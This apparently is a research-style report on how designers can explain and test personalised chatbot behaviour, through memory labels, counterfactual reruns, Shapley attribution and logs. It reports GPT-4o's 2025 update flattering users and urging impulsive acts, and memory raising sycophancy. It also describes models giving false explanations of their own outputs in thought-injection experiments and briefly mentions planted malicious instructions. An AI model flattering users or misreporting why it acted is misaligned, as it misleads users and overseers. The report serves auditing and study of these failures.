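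*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) examined Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button. The researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations. They then bought ads aimed at those volunteers so that they could compare the explanations with the known targeting criteria. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basic details such as age and location, they gave at most one of the attributes the advertiser had chosen, and it tended to be the one that the most people shared. An advertiser who targeted people by a sensitive trait could therefore hide this by adding a second criterion that almost everybody met.

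The finding about a single attribute describes a version of the feature that Facebook has since changed. In 2019 Facebook began to show more of the interests and categories that had matched a user to an ad, and in 2023 its parent company, Meta, added information about how users' activity feeds the machine-learning models that choose ads.

In late 2022, TikTok introduced "Why this video", which gives reasons for a recommendation, such as the user's likes and comments, the accounts they follow, or the video's popularity in their region. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared these reasons with what automated accounts had done on TikTok. Many of the reasons were generic, and some were false. For example, TikTok sometimes cited an account's comments on similar videos when the account had never commented. In January 2026, a joint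 venture took over TikTok's American service and planned to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data, so the results may not apply to what those users see now.

Both audits depended on the researchers knowing the right answer in advance, which they did because they had set the targeting criteria or controlled the accounts. Someone could similarly test whether a chatbot's source labels give the right provenance, by planting a memory and seeing whether the label appears when it should. Finding out what influenced the reply requires running the request again with something changed, because a chatbot's reply, unlike a targeted ad, has no definite list of criteria behind it.

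### What users want to see, and what a partial list can do

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young students, about chatbot memory, particularly ChatGPT's. One participant said that ChatGPT showed when it had updated a memory but never which memory it had used, and wondered whether it used them all. The Sources panel, introduced after these interviews, was meant to fill this gap.

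Other participants complained that old material turned up in the wrong place. One had asked about combustion, and those questions later surfaced in unrelated coursework. Another gave up and started again because the model kept rewriting code to fit the first requirement it had received. Participants wanted to know which old memory a new one had replaced, and one suggested a warning icon that would ask the user to accept each update. Some also wanted to see and delete what the system had inferred about them, and to know how confident it was. OpenAI and Anthropic now let users read and correct much of what their assistants have saved, but neither describes a way to see how confident the model is in an inference.

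Several participants misunderstood the feature itself. Some thought a chatbot's memory lasted only for one conversation, so they had no reason to look for a list of memories. Another doubted that pressing delete removed anything from the company's database. The study identifies kinds of complaint, but 18 participants are too few to show how common they are.

Partial displays are good at exposing entries that are wrong or out of date. A user can see that "user is strictly vegetarian" is false and delete it without knowing whether it caused the refusal. Such errors are probably common, given the poorly supported entries that Dash and colleagues found among ChatGPT's saved memories. In OpenAI's example of an outdated memory, a user who is back home in California asks for take-out that evening, and the assistant recommends places in Singapore because its information about the user's location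 is out of date. An old note about the trip would be easy to recognise in a list and quick to correct.

Designers can also use a partial list to choose what to test first, but they or the user may not look beyond it. If a user deletes the one listed source and the behaviour continues, the cause may be an unlisted chat, a connected app or an inference, and the panel doesn't show which.

A label under a reply is easier to find than a settings page. The participant who asked which memories ChatGPT used had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. A Sources button would have appeared under the reply that prompted the question. The button is less helpful to users who don't notice a problem. If the assistant had left out the steakhouses without mentioning the user's diet, the user might have taken the remaining restaurants for an ordinary list and never pressed it.

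## Can designers find the cause by running the system again with something changed?

A source label can show a designer that the vegetarian note was in the context when the assistant refused to suggest a steakhouse. A counterfactual test can show whether the note caused the refusal. The designer sends the same request to the same version of the model many times with the note and many times without it. This works through an ordinary paid interface, because the designer only has to edit the context and read the replies.

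Because single replies vary by chance, the test has to compare two collections of them, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar do in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). If D is the distribution of replies to the original input and D′ the distribution after the change, the starting assumption is that the change has no effect:

H₀: D = D′

They collect k replies under each condition, convert them to embeddings, and measure how alike the replies are within the original collection and between the two collections. If the change has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look much the same. To see whether chance could explain the gap between them, their software pools the 2k replies, deals them at random into two new groups and measures the gap again, B times over. The p-value is

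p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + B)

The shuffling reuses the same replies, so it needs no further calls to the model. A small p-value suggests that the change had an effect, and the size of the gap indicates how large the effect was. A large p-value doesn't prove that the note had no influence, since there may have been too few replies to detect it, or the embeddings may not capture the difference.

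For a specific complaint, designers can more simply measure what the user complained about, such as the share of replies that leave out steakhouses. But this measure can miss other effects. For example, Hu and colleagues found that with memory switched on, replies to related questions became more alike and used more deferential wording.

The designer also has to decide where to remove the note. Removing it from the finished context tests only how it affects the writing of the reply. If the designer deletes it from the memory store instead, the test covers the whole product, because the software may then retrieve a different note or search the web for "restaurants" instead of "vegetarian restaurants". In a long conversation, the assistant's earlier replies may already reflect the note, so the designer has to rerun the conversation from the first reply that the note could have affected.

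### What the log has to contain

None of this is possible unless the product kept a record when the user sent the request. The designer needs:

- the complete text the model received, in order, including standing instructions, notes and retrieved passages;
- the exact model version and the settings sent with the request;
- the tools the model could use, such as a restaurant search, with each call it made and each result that came back;
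- the contents of the memory store at that moment, and the version of the software that searched it;
- details that change between runs, such as the date, the local time and the user's location;
- the original reply.

Designers can easily get the settings wrong when they run a system again. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed repeated runs of assistants that handle financial tasks. The logs gave a temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests had not included a temperature. A designer who relied on those logs would have repeated the request under different conditions.

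Recording takes very little time. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present a tool that records each exchange between an assistant's software and the model or an outside service. In their tests, recording added 23 microseconds per exchange, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. A bigger obstacle may be privacy, because the log stores personal information and may keep a note that the user has since deleted.

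With a complete log, software can replay the original run exactly by supplying the recorded replies instead of calling the model. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the conditions for this: the code and starting state must be the same, the software around the model must behave identically when given the same inputs, the log must contain every outside input that affected the run, and the replay must check that each recorded result matches the request it answers. An exact replay shows only what happened, so to find out what would have happened without the note, the designer has to run at least part of the system live.

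Chronicle lets designers do this by reusing some recorded steps and running the others again. Which steps are reused affects the answer. Suppose the vegetarian note had changed the restaurant search. If the designer reuses the recorded search results, the steakhouses will still be missing after the note is removed, and the note will seem to have had no influence. If the assistant searches again, it may send a query that isn't in the log, and today's results may differ from those of three weeks ago.

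Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models' outputs still vary because of rounding in their arithmetic and the way the provider groups requests for processing. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. Runs with the same outcome can also take different steps to reach it. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%.

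### When either of two memories is enough

Removing one memory at a time can mislead designers even with a perfect log and unlimited runs. In an invented example, memory A is "user is strictly vegetarian" and memory B is "user wants restaurants without meat". The designer measures how often the assistant avoids steakhouses with each combination of the two memories in the context.

| Memories in the context | Replies that avoid steakhouses |
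|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| A only | 85% |
| B only | 80% |
| A and B | 90% |

Removing A from the full context lowers the figure from 90% to 80%, and removing B lowers it to 85%. This method, known as leave-one-out, therefore attributes 10 points to A and 5 to B. Together the memories raise the figure by 85 points, from 5% to 90%, but the method accounts for only 15 of them because either memory alone is enough to keep most of the steakhouses out.

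Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over the orders in which the memories could be added. If A comes first, it raises the figure from 5% to 85%, or 80 points. If it comes second, it raises it from 80% to 90%, or 10 points. The average is 45. For B, the two steps are 75 and 5 points, and the average is 40. The credits now add up to the full 85. In general, if v(S) is the share of replies that avoid steakhouses when the set of memories S is in the context, the credit for memory i is

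φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(memories before i, and i) − v(memories before i)]

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same formula to value the documents behind an AI-written summary. It lists the properties that make the formula attractive: the credits add up to the total, documents that contribute equally get equal credit, and a document that never makes a difference gets none. Documents that repeat one another also get low values, which encourages writers to produce something new. These low values can be a problem for a designer, though. If ten notes say the user is vegetarian, each may get about a tenth of the credit, and none will stand out on a list of causes.

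A Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of a repair. Note A has 45 points of credit, but deleting it lowers the figure by only 10. The designer has to delete both notes to bring the steakhouses back, which is easier to see from the four percentages than from either set of scores.

Leave-one-out makes the opposite mistake when a result needs two causes together. If the assistant avoided steakhouses only when both notes were present, removing either would end the behaviour, so each would get full credit. Shah tested Shapley values on an artificial process that failed only when two particular steps out of three went wrong. Those steps received credits of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received almost nothing. The credits summed to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91.

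A designer who can't test every combination can start by switching off all memory, which can reveal large effects. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that in tests of assistants with memory, the rate of sycophancy failures, where the assistant agrees with the user when it shouldn't, rose from 19.3% without memory to between about 37.5% and 44.9% with it. If the refusals continue with memory off, testing the notes one by one is probably pointless. If they stop, the designer can add notes back one at a time, which would expose both A and B in the example. This would miss causes that work only in combination, so it is worth removing notes one at a time as well.

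### How many runs are enough?

The percentages in the example are exact because they are invented. A real designer has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. With n runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the effect of removing A, with 50 runs per condition, this is

√[(0.9 × 0.1)/50 + (0.8 × 0.2)/50] ≈ 0.07

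The 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 24. The designer therefore can't rule out that removing A has no effect while B is present. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 400 runs per condition.

The combined effect of the two notes is much easier to detect. With 50 runs, its standard error is about 5 points, which is small compared with the 85-point difference. The Shapley value of 45 for A is also fairly secure, with a standard error of just under 5 points. But these runs aren't enough to rank A above B as the main cause, because their Shapley values differ by 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 8.

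A handful of identical results is weak evidence that a system is stable. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight will all agree about 43% of the time. Testing many notes also risks false positives. If a designer tests 40 notes at the usual 5% threshold and none has any influence, about two will appear to matter by chance. Rauba and colleagues' method allows a correction for multiple comparisons.

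### Context attribution with fewer runs

With 20 notes there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, which is too many to test in practice. Researchers have developed methods that take less computation to estimate how much each part of a context contributed to a reply, a task known as context attribution.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the context, each sentence having an even chance of staying. For each altered context, they calculate the probability p that the model would write the original reply. They then fit a linear model to the results:

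log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, shrinks small weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets ContextCite work with few runs. In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences using 32 altered contexts, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

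Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarising with two small language models. Even with only 32 altered contexts, it consistently matched or beat methods that need less computation, including those based on the models' attention weights or on how similar each sentence's meaning is to the reply's. In a separate test, they planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

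For personalisation, the method has three drawbacks. It assumes that the effects of different sentences add up, at least on the scale in the formula, and overlapping memories such as A and B break that assumption. It also needs the probability of a given reply, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide. Finally, it explains only words the model wrote, so it can score the notes behind a sentence warning about the user's diet but can't explain why a steakhouse is missing from a list.

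*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second and third problems by estimating Shapley values from yes-or-no outcomes. The tool removes parts of a prompt, asks the model for ten replies to each altered version, and records the share that meet a condition the user has set. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat, and it correctly answers no. Scoring whole sentences gave only a rough idea of the reason. After the user split the sentences into phrases, the scores identified the tartare, the fact that it was the only dish, and the customer's dislike of raw meat. A designer could likewise set the condition that a reply includes a steakhouse. But the default limit is 2n + 2,048 altered prompts for n parts, so a profile of 20 notes could require up to 20,880 replies.

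Other successors need fewer runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, which uses the attention components inside the model. AT2 learns once how far to trust each component by comparing its weights with the results of real removals. It can then score the context of a new reply without removing anything, and its scores were about as good as those from methods that make many removals for each reply. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that fits decision trees to the results of removals to detect when two inputs matter together. It predicted the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs separately, and it needed a tenth of the runs of an earlier method for finding combinations.

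Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out effect with a number of model calls that doesn't grow with the length of the context. Instead of deleting a passage, they reduce the attention the model can give it by degrees. They measure how the probability of the reply begins to change, and use random combinations of passages to estimate how the change would continue if a passage disappeared entirely. For an error of about ε, the number of calls grows in proportion to

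√log(1/ε) / ε

The guarantee holds only if the successive corrections in this estimate shrink fast enough. They did in a small test with 12 passages and a model of about a billion weights, but Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that removing each passage in turn may have been quicker. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations. Because it estimates leave-one-out effects, it would still give A and B only 10 and 5 points.

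*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for designers who can see only text. A separate program is trained on a model's past prompts and replies to learn which sentences in a prompt tend to go with which sentences in a reply. It can then score a new reply without calling the original model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal, so a high score for the vegetarian note would give a designer a reason to test it first but wouldn't replace the test.

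A low score can be hard to interpret under any of these methods. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four of them, including ContextCite, on models before and after training on relevant material, and found that the rankings of the passages changed considerably. Once a model had information in its weights, removing a passage with the same information made less difference. Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because the passage still supports the answer, but a score near zero is correct if it is meant to measure how much the reply would have changed without the passage. For example, a note that the user likes short answers has no influence on a model that would have answered briefly anyway.

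### ConMem: testing a memory before storing it

ConMem, the method behind the vegetarian example, runs a counterfactual test on each candidate memory before it can cause problems. A language model invents three future requests. The memory should help with the first and be irrelevant to the second. The third contains a change, such as a different person or an updated fact, that makes careless use of the memory risky. The model answers each request once with the memory and once without it.

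Two further calls to a language model assess each pair of replies. A quality judge, which sees the earlier conversation but not the memory, picks the better reply without knowing which is which. An attribution auditor sees the memory as well, and decides whether it changed the reply and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky. For the first request, a useful change that also improves the reply scores +1 and a risky one −1. For the second, an unnecessary change scores −0.5 and a risky one −1. For the third, the scores are +0.5 for a useful change, −0.5 for an unnecessary one and −1.5 for a risky one. Anything else scores zero. The total effect is the average:

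CMTE = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

ConMem stores the memory if the score is positive and rejects it if the score is negative. If the score is zero, ConMem calls the model again to decide. Suppose the auditor identified the diet as the colleague's, and marked the vegetarian note as risky in the first and third requests and irrelevant in the second. The score would be (−1 + 0 − 1.5)/3, or about −0.83, and ConMem would reject the note.

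Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem on MemAlign, their benchmark of 1,079 memories that users had judged. The table compares ConMem with two earlier methods, adapted for the same test, and with a rule that stores everything. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on wanted and unwanted memories, so a method can't score well just by favouring the larger group.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Unwanted memories rejected |
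|---|---|---|---|
| ConMem | 75.16% | 64.15% | 39.33% |
| MemoryBank | 67.19% | 67.95% | 69.67% |
| A-MAC | 69.33% | 51.91% | 12.71% |
| Store everything | 72.2% | 50% | 0% |

ConMem is only three points more accurate than storing everything, and MemoryBank has better balanced accuracy. ConMem kept 182 of the 300 unwanted memories. It did especially poorly on memories that were acceptable in one setting but not another, rejecting only 4 of 31. It rejected 5 of the 15 memories that attached a fact to the wrong person, as the vegetarian note does. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6, its accuracy rose to 77.85% and its balanced accuracy to 70.93%.

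The users' judgements in MemAlign are real, but a language model wrote the conversations from the memory, the user's feedback and the correct decision. Zhang and colleagues had another model and two researchers check that the conversations didn't give the decision away, but real conversations may still be harder to judge.

The accuracy figures don't show a weakness of ConMem as a causal test. It runs each condition once, at a temperature of zero, and uses a model, the auditor, instead of repeated runs to judge whether the memory caused the difference between two replies. Accuracy fell to 55.05% when Zhang and colleagues removed the auditor, so much depends on its judgement. ConMem also tests each memory with no others present. In the invented example, it would measure the 80 points that A adds on its own but not the overlap with B.

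ConMem selects what to store. It doesn't explain a past reply, because it uses three invented requests instead of rerunning the one that led to the user's complaint. A designer could replace them with the logged request, but would then need the full original context and many more runs.

### Cost, judges and causes that aren't text

Even the simplest version of the test, which removes each of 20 notes in turn, takes 1,050 replies if each condition is run 50 times, counting the full profile as a condition. That may be reasonable for a fault that affects thousands of users, but hardly for every complaint. ConMem makes at least 14 model calls for each memory. These calls took an average of 348 seconds in total, although a product could run many of them in parallel.

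Someone or something also has to classify the replies. A simple rule can check whether a list contains a steakhouse, but judging whether a reply is patronising usually takes a person or another language model. Shah warns that using a model as a judge adds noise, and prefers fixed rules where they are possible. If a judge misclassifies 10% of replies at random under both conditions, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. Errors that aren't random are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. A judge that treats any mention of vegetables as avoiding steak could do this, and extra runs would make the false result look more certain.

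A designer cannot always remove one cause by itself. A user vector or a set of extra weights is not text, and the designer can switch it off only as a whole. A sentence in a background summary may combine several facts, so removing it can change more than one thing at once.

The model may also infer a trait from the way the user writes. The designer can reword the request to hide the clue, but this may also change the request's meaning or tone, and the inference may rest on several clues. Changing the inference directly requires access to the model's activations. If the supplier has withdrawn the model version that produced the original reply, the designer can test the notes only on its replacement, which may respond to them differently.

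## How can designers tell a personal adaptation from a change to the whole product?

Suppose an assistant's tone becomes warmer over a few weeks. The assistant may have stored something new about the user, or the company may have replaced the model, edited its hidden instructions, sent the user's requests to a different model or put the user in an experiment. The user can't tell which, because they see only the replies they receive. Designers can tell if they kept the right records or can compare groups of users who differ in one known respect.

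### Causes and the records that identify them

| What changed | Whose replies change | Record that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory about the user | That user's | Dated copies of the memory, and the context sent with each request |
| The model | Everyone's on that version | The exact model version behind each reply |
| Hidden instructions or settings | Everyone's who receives them | Dated copies of the instructions, and the settings actually sent |
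| Routing to another model | Those of users whose messages trigger the switch | The model that answered each message, and the reason for the switch |
| An experiment | Those of users chosen at random | The experiments each account was in, with dates |
| Software or hardware that runs the model | Those of users whose requests reach the faulty servers | The software build and server for each request |

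OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give examples of product-wide changes. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, so a user who reopened an old chat saw the same history but got a different model. In January 2026, OpenAI edited the hidden instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. A user could easily have mistaken that change for ChatGPT adapting to them personally.

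The same month, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of its settings, and accidentally shortened it at a third, "Extended". It restored Extended 25 days later. Until then, a record of OpenAI's intended settings would have been wrong about Extended.

Routing can change the model in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies to single messages, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that users who didn't ask got no notice. Someone who mentioned a divorce and got an unusually careful answer might have concluded that ChatGPT had classified them as fragile. ChatGPT also automatically switches subscribers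 on the $200 plan to an older model when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

Even knowing the exact model version isn't always enough to tell a personal adaptation from a change to the whole product. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes a faulty upgrade to the software that runs Anthropic's models. The upgrade made some of Claude Opus 4.1's replies worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025, although the version number stayed the same.

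### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had started drawing on users' past conversations only two weeks earlier, so a user who noticed the flattery had some reason to think their own profile had caused it.

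The main cause was the model's training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights affect what the model learns. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

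The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Those given the new model seemed to like it. But the model had just been trained to earn the same kind of feedback, so the ratings were unlikely to expose the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

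OpenAI said, without giving figures, that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. If that is right, the flattery some users saw came from both an update that everyone received and personal information that strengthened its effect. Turning memory off might then have reduced the flattery for those users without ending it.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So within a week, a user could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it hadn't announced the update in advance.

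### Three faults in Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a month of complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults in the systems that run it. None involved personalisation, but they affected some users much more than others.

From 5 August, a fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load between servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer that user's follow-up messages too. On Google Cloud, which also offers Claude, the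 fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Two people could therefore have used the same model for the same work and had quite different experiences.

The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so Thai or Chinese characters might appear in an English reply. The other came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the software discard the most probable token. This depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran beforehand or whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

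Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts their success rate from 90% to 50%. The overall success rate then falls by only 0.32 percentage points. A tester would need about 70,000 requests from before the fault and as many from after it for that drop to equal two standard errors. The few users stuck on a faulty server would have noticed the problem much sooner.

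Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing the failures they needed to reproduce. The first complaints came in early August and looked like normal variation in feedback, so Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

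### Later cases that looked personal

One of three faults that Anthropic reported in April 2026 depended on users' habits. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company meant to save computation by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. A programmer who took long lunch breaks could have had this problem every afternoon while a colleague who worked straight through never saw it. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug because an unrelated internal experiment and a change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it.

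In the other two cases, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of tests had found no harm from the instruction. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the hidden instructions to measure the effect of each. This is a counterfactual test on text that all users share. They used a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop in one, and withdrew the instruction.

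InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Dated files are better evidence than a user's memory of how the assistant behaved before, but comparing behaviour before and after doesn't show which of several changes caused the shift.

Sometimes users have changed how they use the product as well. When people complained that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex was getting worse, its team linked users' reports to the hardware that had handled their requests. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team found several small causes rather than one large one, including slightly worse performance on some older hardware. Codex was also replacing the conversation with a summary in a growing share of sessions, and performance fell with each summary.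 Users were also connecting more outside tools. Such findings aren't final, though. In January 2026 a user called johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, reported tracing a fault that had been in Codex since 1 October 2025, before the team's investigation.

A feature that only some users choose can also change the product for everyone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Replies written with ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. This suggested that the setting was responsible, and its playful instructions did explain part of the pattern.

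But as training continued, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. A user who had never chosen that personality could still get replies that mentioned goblins, and nothing in their memory or settings would have explained why.

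### Randomised comparisons and control groups

Designers can separate personalisation from other changes by leaving personalisation off for a random group of users. This control group gets the same models, instructions and updates as everyone else. Users who turn memory off themselves are a poor substitute, since they may differ from other users in what they ask and how much they worry about privacy.

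Suppose reviewers judge what share of replies are flattering in each group, before and after a model update. The figures are invented.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Control | 8% | 20% | +12 points |

Flattery rose by 12 points even without personalisation, so most of the increase came from something that affected everyone. It rose by 8 points more in the personalised group, which suggests that memory amplified the change. A comparison like this could have tested OpenAI's statement about memory and sycophancy. The designers would also have to give the update to a random half of each group to be sure that the update, and not something else that happened at the same time, caused the 12-point rise.

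Designers have to keep a control group without personalisation for months, because the system's memory of a user builds up slowly. The comparison can also miss effects that spread through training. If personalised users' ratings help train the next model, the control group gets that model too. Both groups would then change, as with the goblins, and the difference between them would understate the effect of personalisation.

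An average effect doesn't explain what happened to one user. Let Yᵢ(1) be user i's outcome with personalisation and Yᵢ(0) their outcome without it. The effect on that user is

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Each user is in only one group, so the experiment never shows both outcomes for the same person. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, which lets designers estimate the average effect of personalisation but not the effect τᵢ on any one user. If 70% of personalised users and 60% of the control group are satisfied, the average gain is 10 points. Personalisation may have made 10% of users satisfied and nobody dissatisfied, or it may have made 40% satisfied and 30% dissatisfied. The experiment gives the same result either way, and a user who complains may belong to that 30%. Designers can estimate the effect for smaller groups, such as users with a dietary note, but those estimates are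 still averages.

To examine one user's case more directly, a designer can replay the user's logged request many times on both model versions, if both are still available, with and without the user's notes. If the flattery appears only on the new version, whether or not the notes are included, the update caused it. If it appears only when the new version has the notes, both the update and the notes were necessary. Replaying the request doesn't show how many other users have the same problem, but the experiment can estimate that.

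Replay can also miss a fault that an experiment or a comparison between servers would reveal. A request that failed on a misconfigured server in August 2025 might have worked when an engineer sent it again and it reached a healthy server. The designer might then have attributed the original reply to chance, or to the user's saved memory if the replay had left that out. If the log had identified the server, the designer could have grouped the complaint with others from the same machine.

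## Can the model itself say why it adapted?

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. A user can type "Why did you leave out the steakhouses?" without opening a settings page, and a designer can ask the same question without a log, repeated runs or access to the model's weights. The answer arrives in seconds, in plain language, and addresses the specific question.

But the answer is a second reply, which the model computes in the same way as the first:

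P(next token | original context, first reply, "Why did you leave out the steakhouses?")

When asked why it adapted, the model can use its list of restaurants and the vegetarian note, if the note is still in the context, to write a reason that fits both. An outsider with the same text could do this too. The model may also have access to some information about its earlier computation, because it recomputes or reuses its activations for the earlier text. However, training mostly rewards answers that people find helpful, whether or not they accurately describe that computation. The software may also have dropped the passages it retrieved for the first reply, or the reasoning the model wrote before that reply.

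A model's explanation can be sensible and still leave out part of the cause. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measures how often stored preferences lead models to omit information that matters for a decision. It reports that Google's Gemini left such information out of 16% of replies without a long memory. Adding 18 ordinary notes raised the figure to 40%, and placing the preference among them raised it to 63%. If Gemini gave the preference as the reason, the user would probably accept that, but about half of the increase came from the unrelated notes.

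### Reasons planted in a model's thinking

To check a model's explanation of its own behaviour, researchers need to know the true reason for that behaviour, and one way to know it is to supply it themselves. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using a method they call thought injection. Researchers can insert text into the reasoning that an open model writes before it answers, and the model continues as if it had written the text itself.

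Hao and colleagues wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that almost always appeared, here Einstein. They then added hints that gave a reason to leave that item out. The "extreme" hints said that the model hated humans and that Einstein was one. The "plausible" hints gave milder reasons, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Three open models answered each request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, giving 45,000 replies. After each of the 30,000 replies to requests with hints, Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing.

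| Model | Item listed: no hint | Item listed: extreme hint | Item listed: plausible hint | Reason disclosed: extreme hint | Reason disclosed: plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints clearly changed the lists, so the written thinking affected the answers. But when asked, the models rarely gave the planted reason, especially when that reason was extreme. They often gave a different one, such as that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century, although his famous papers on relativity date from 1905 and 1915.

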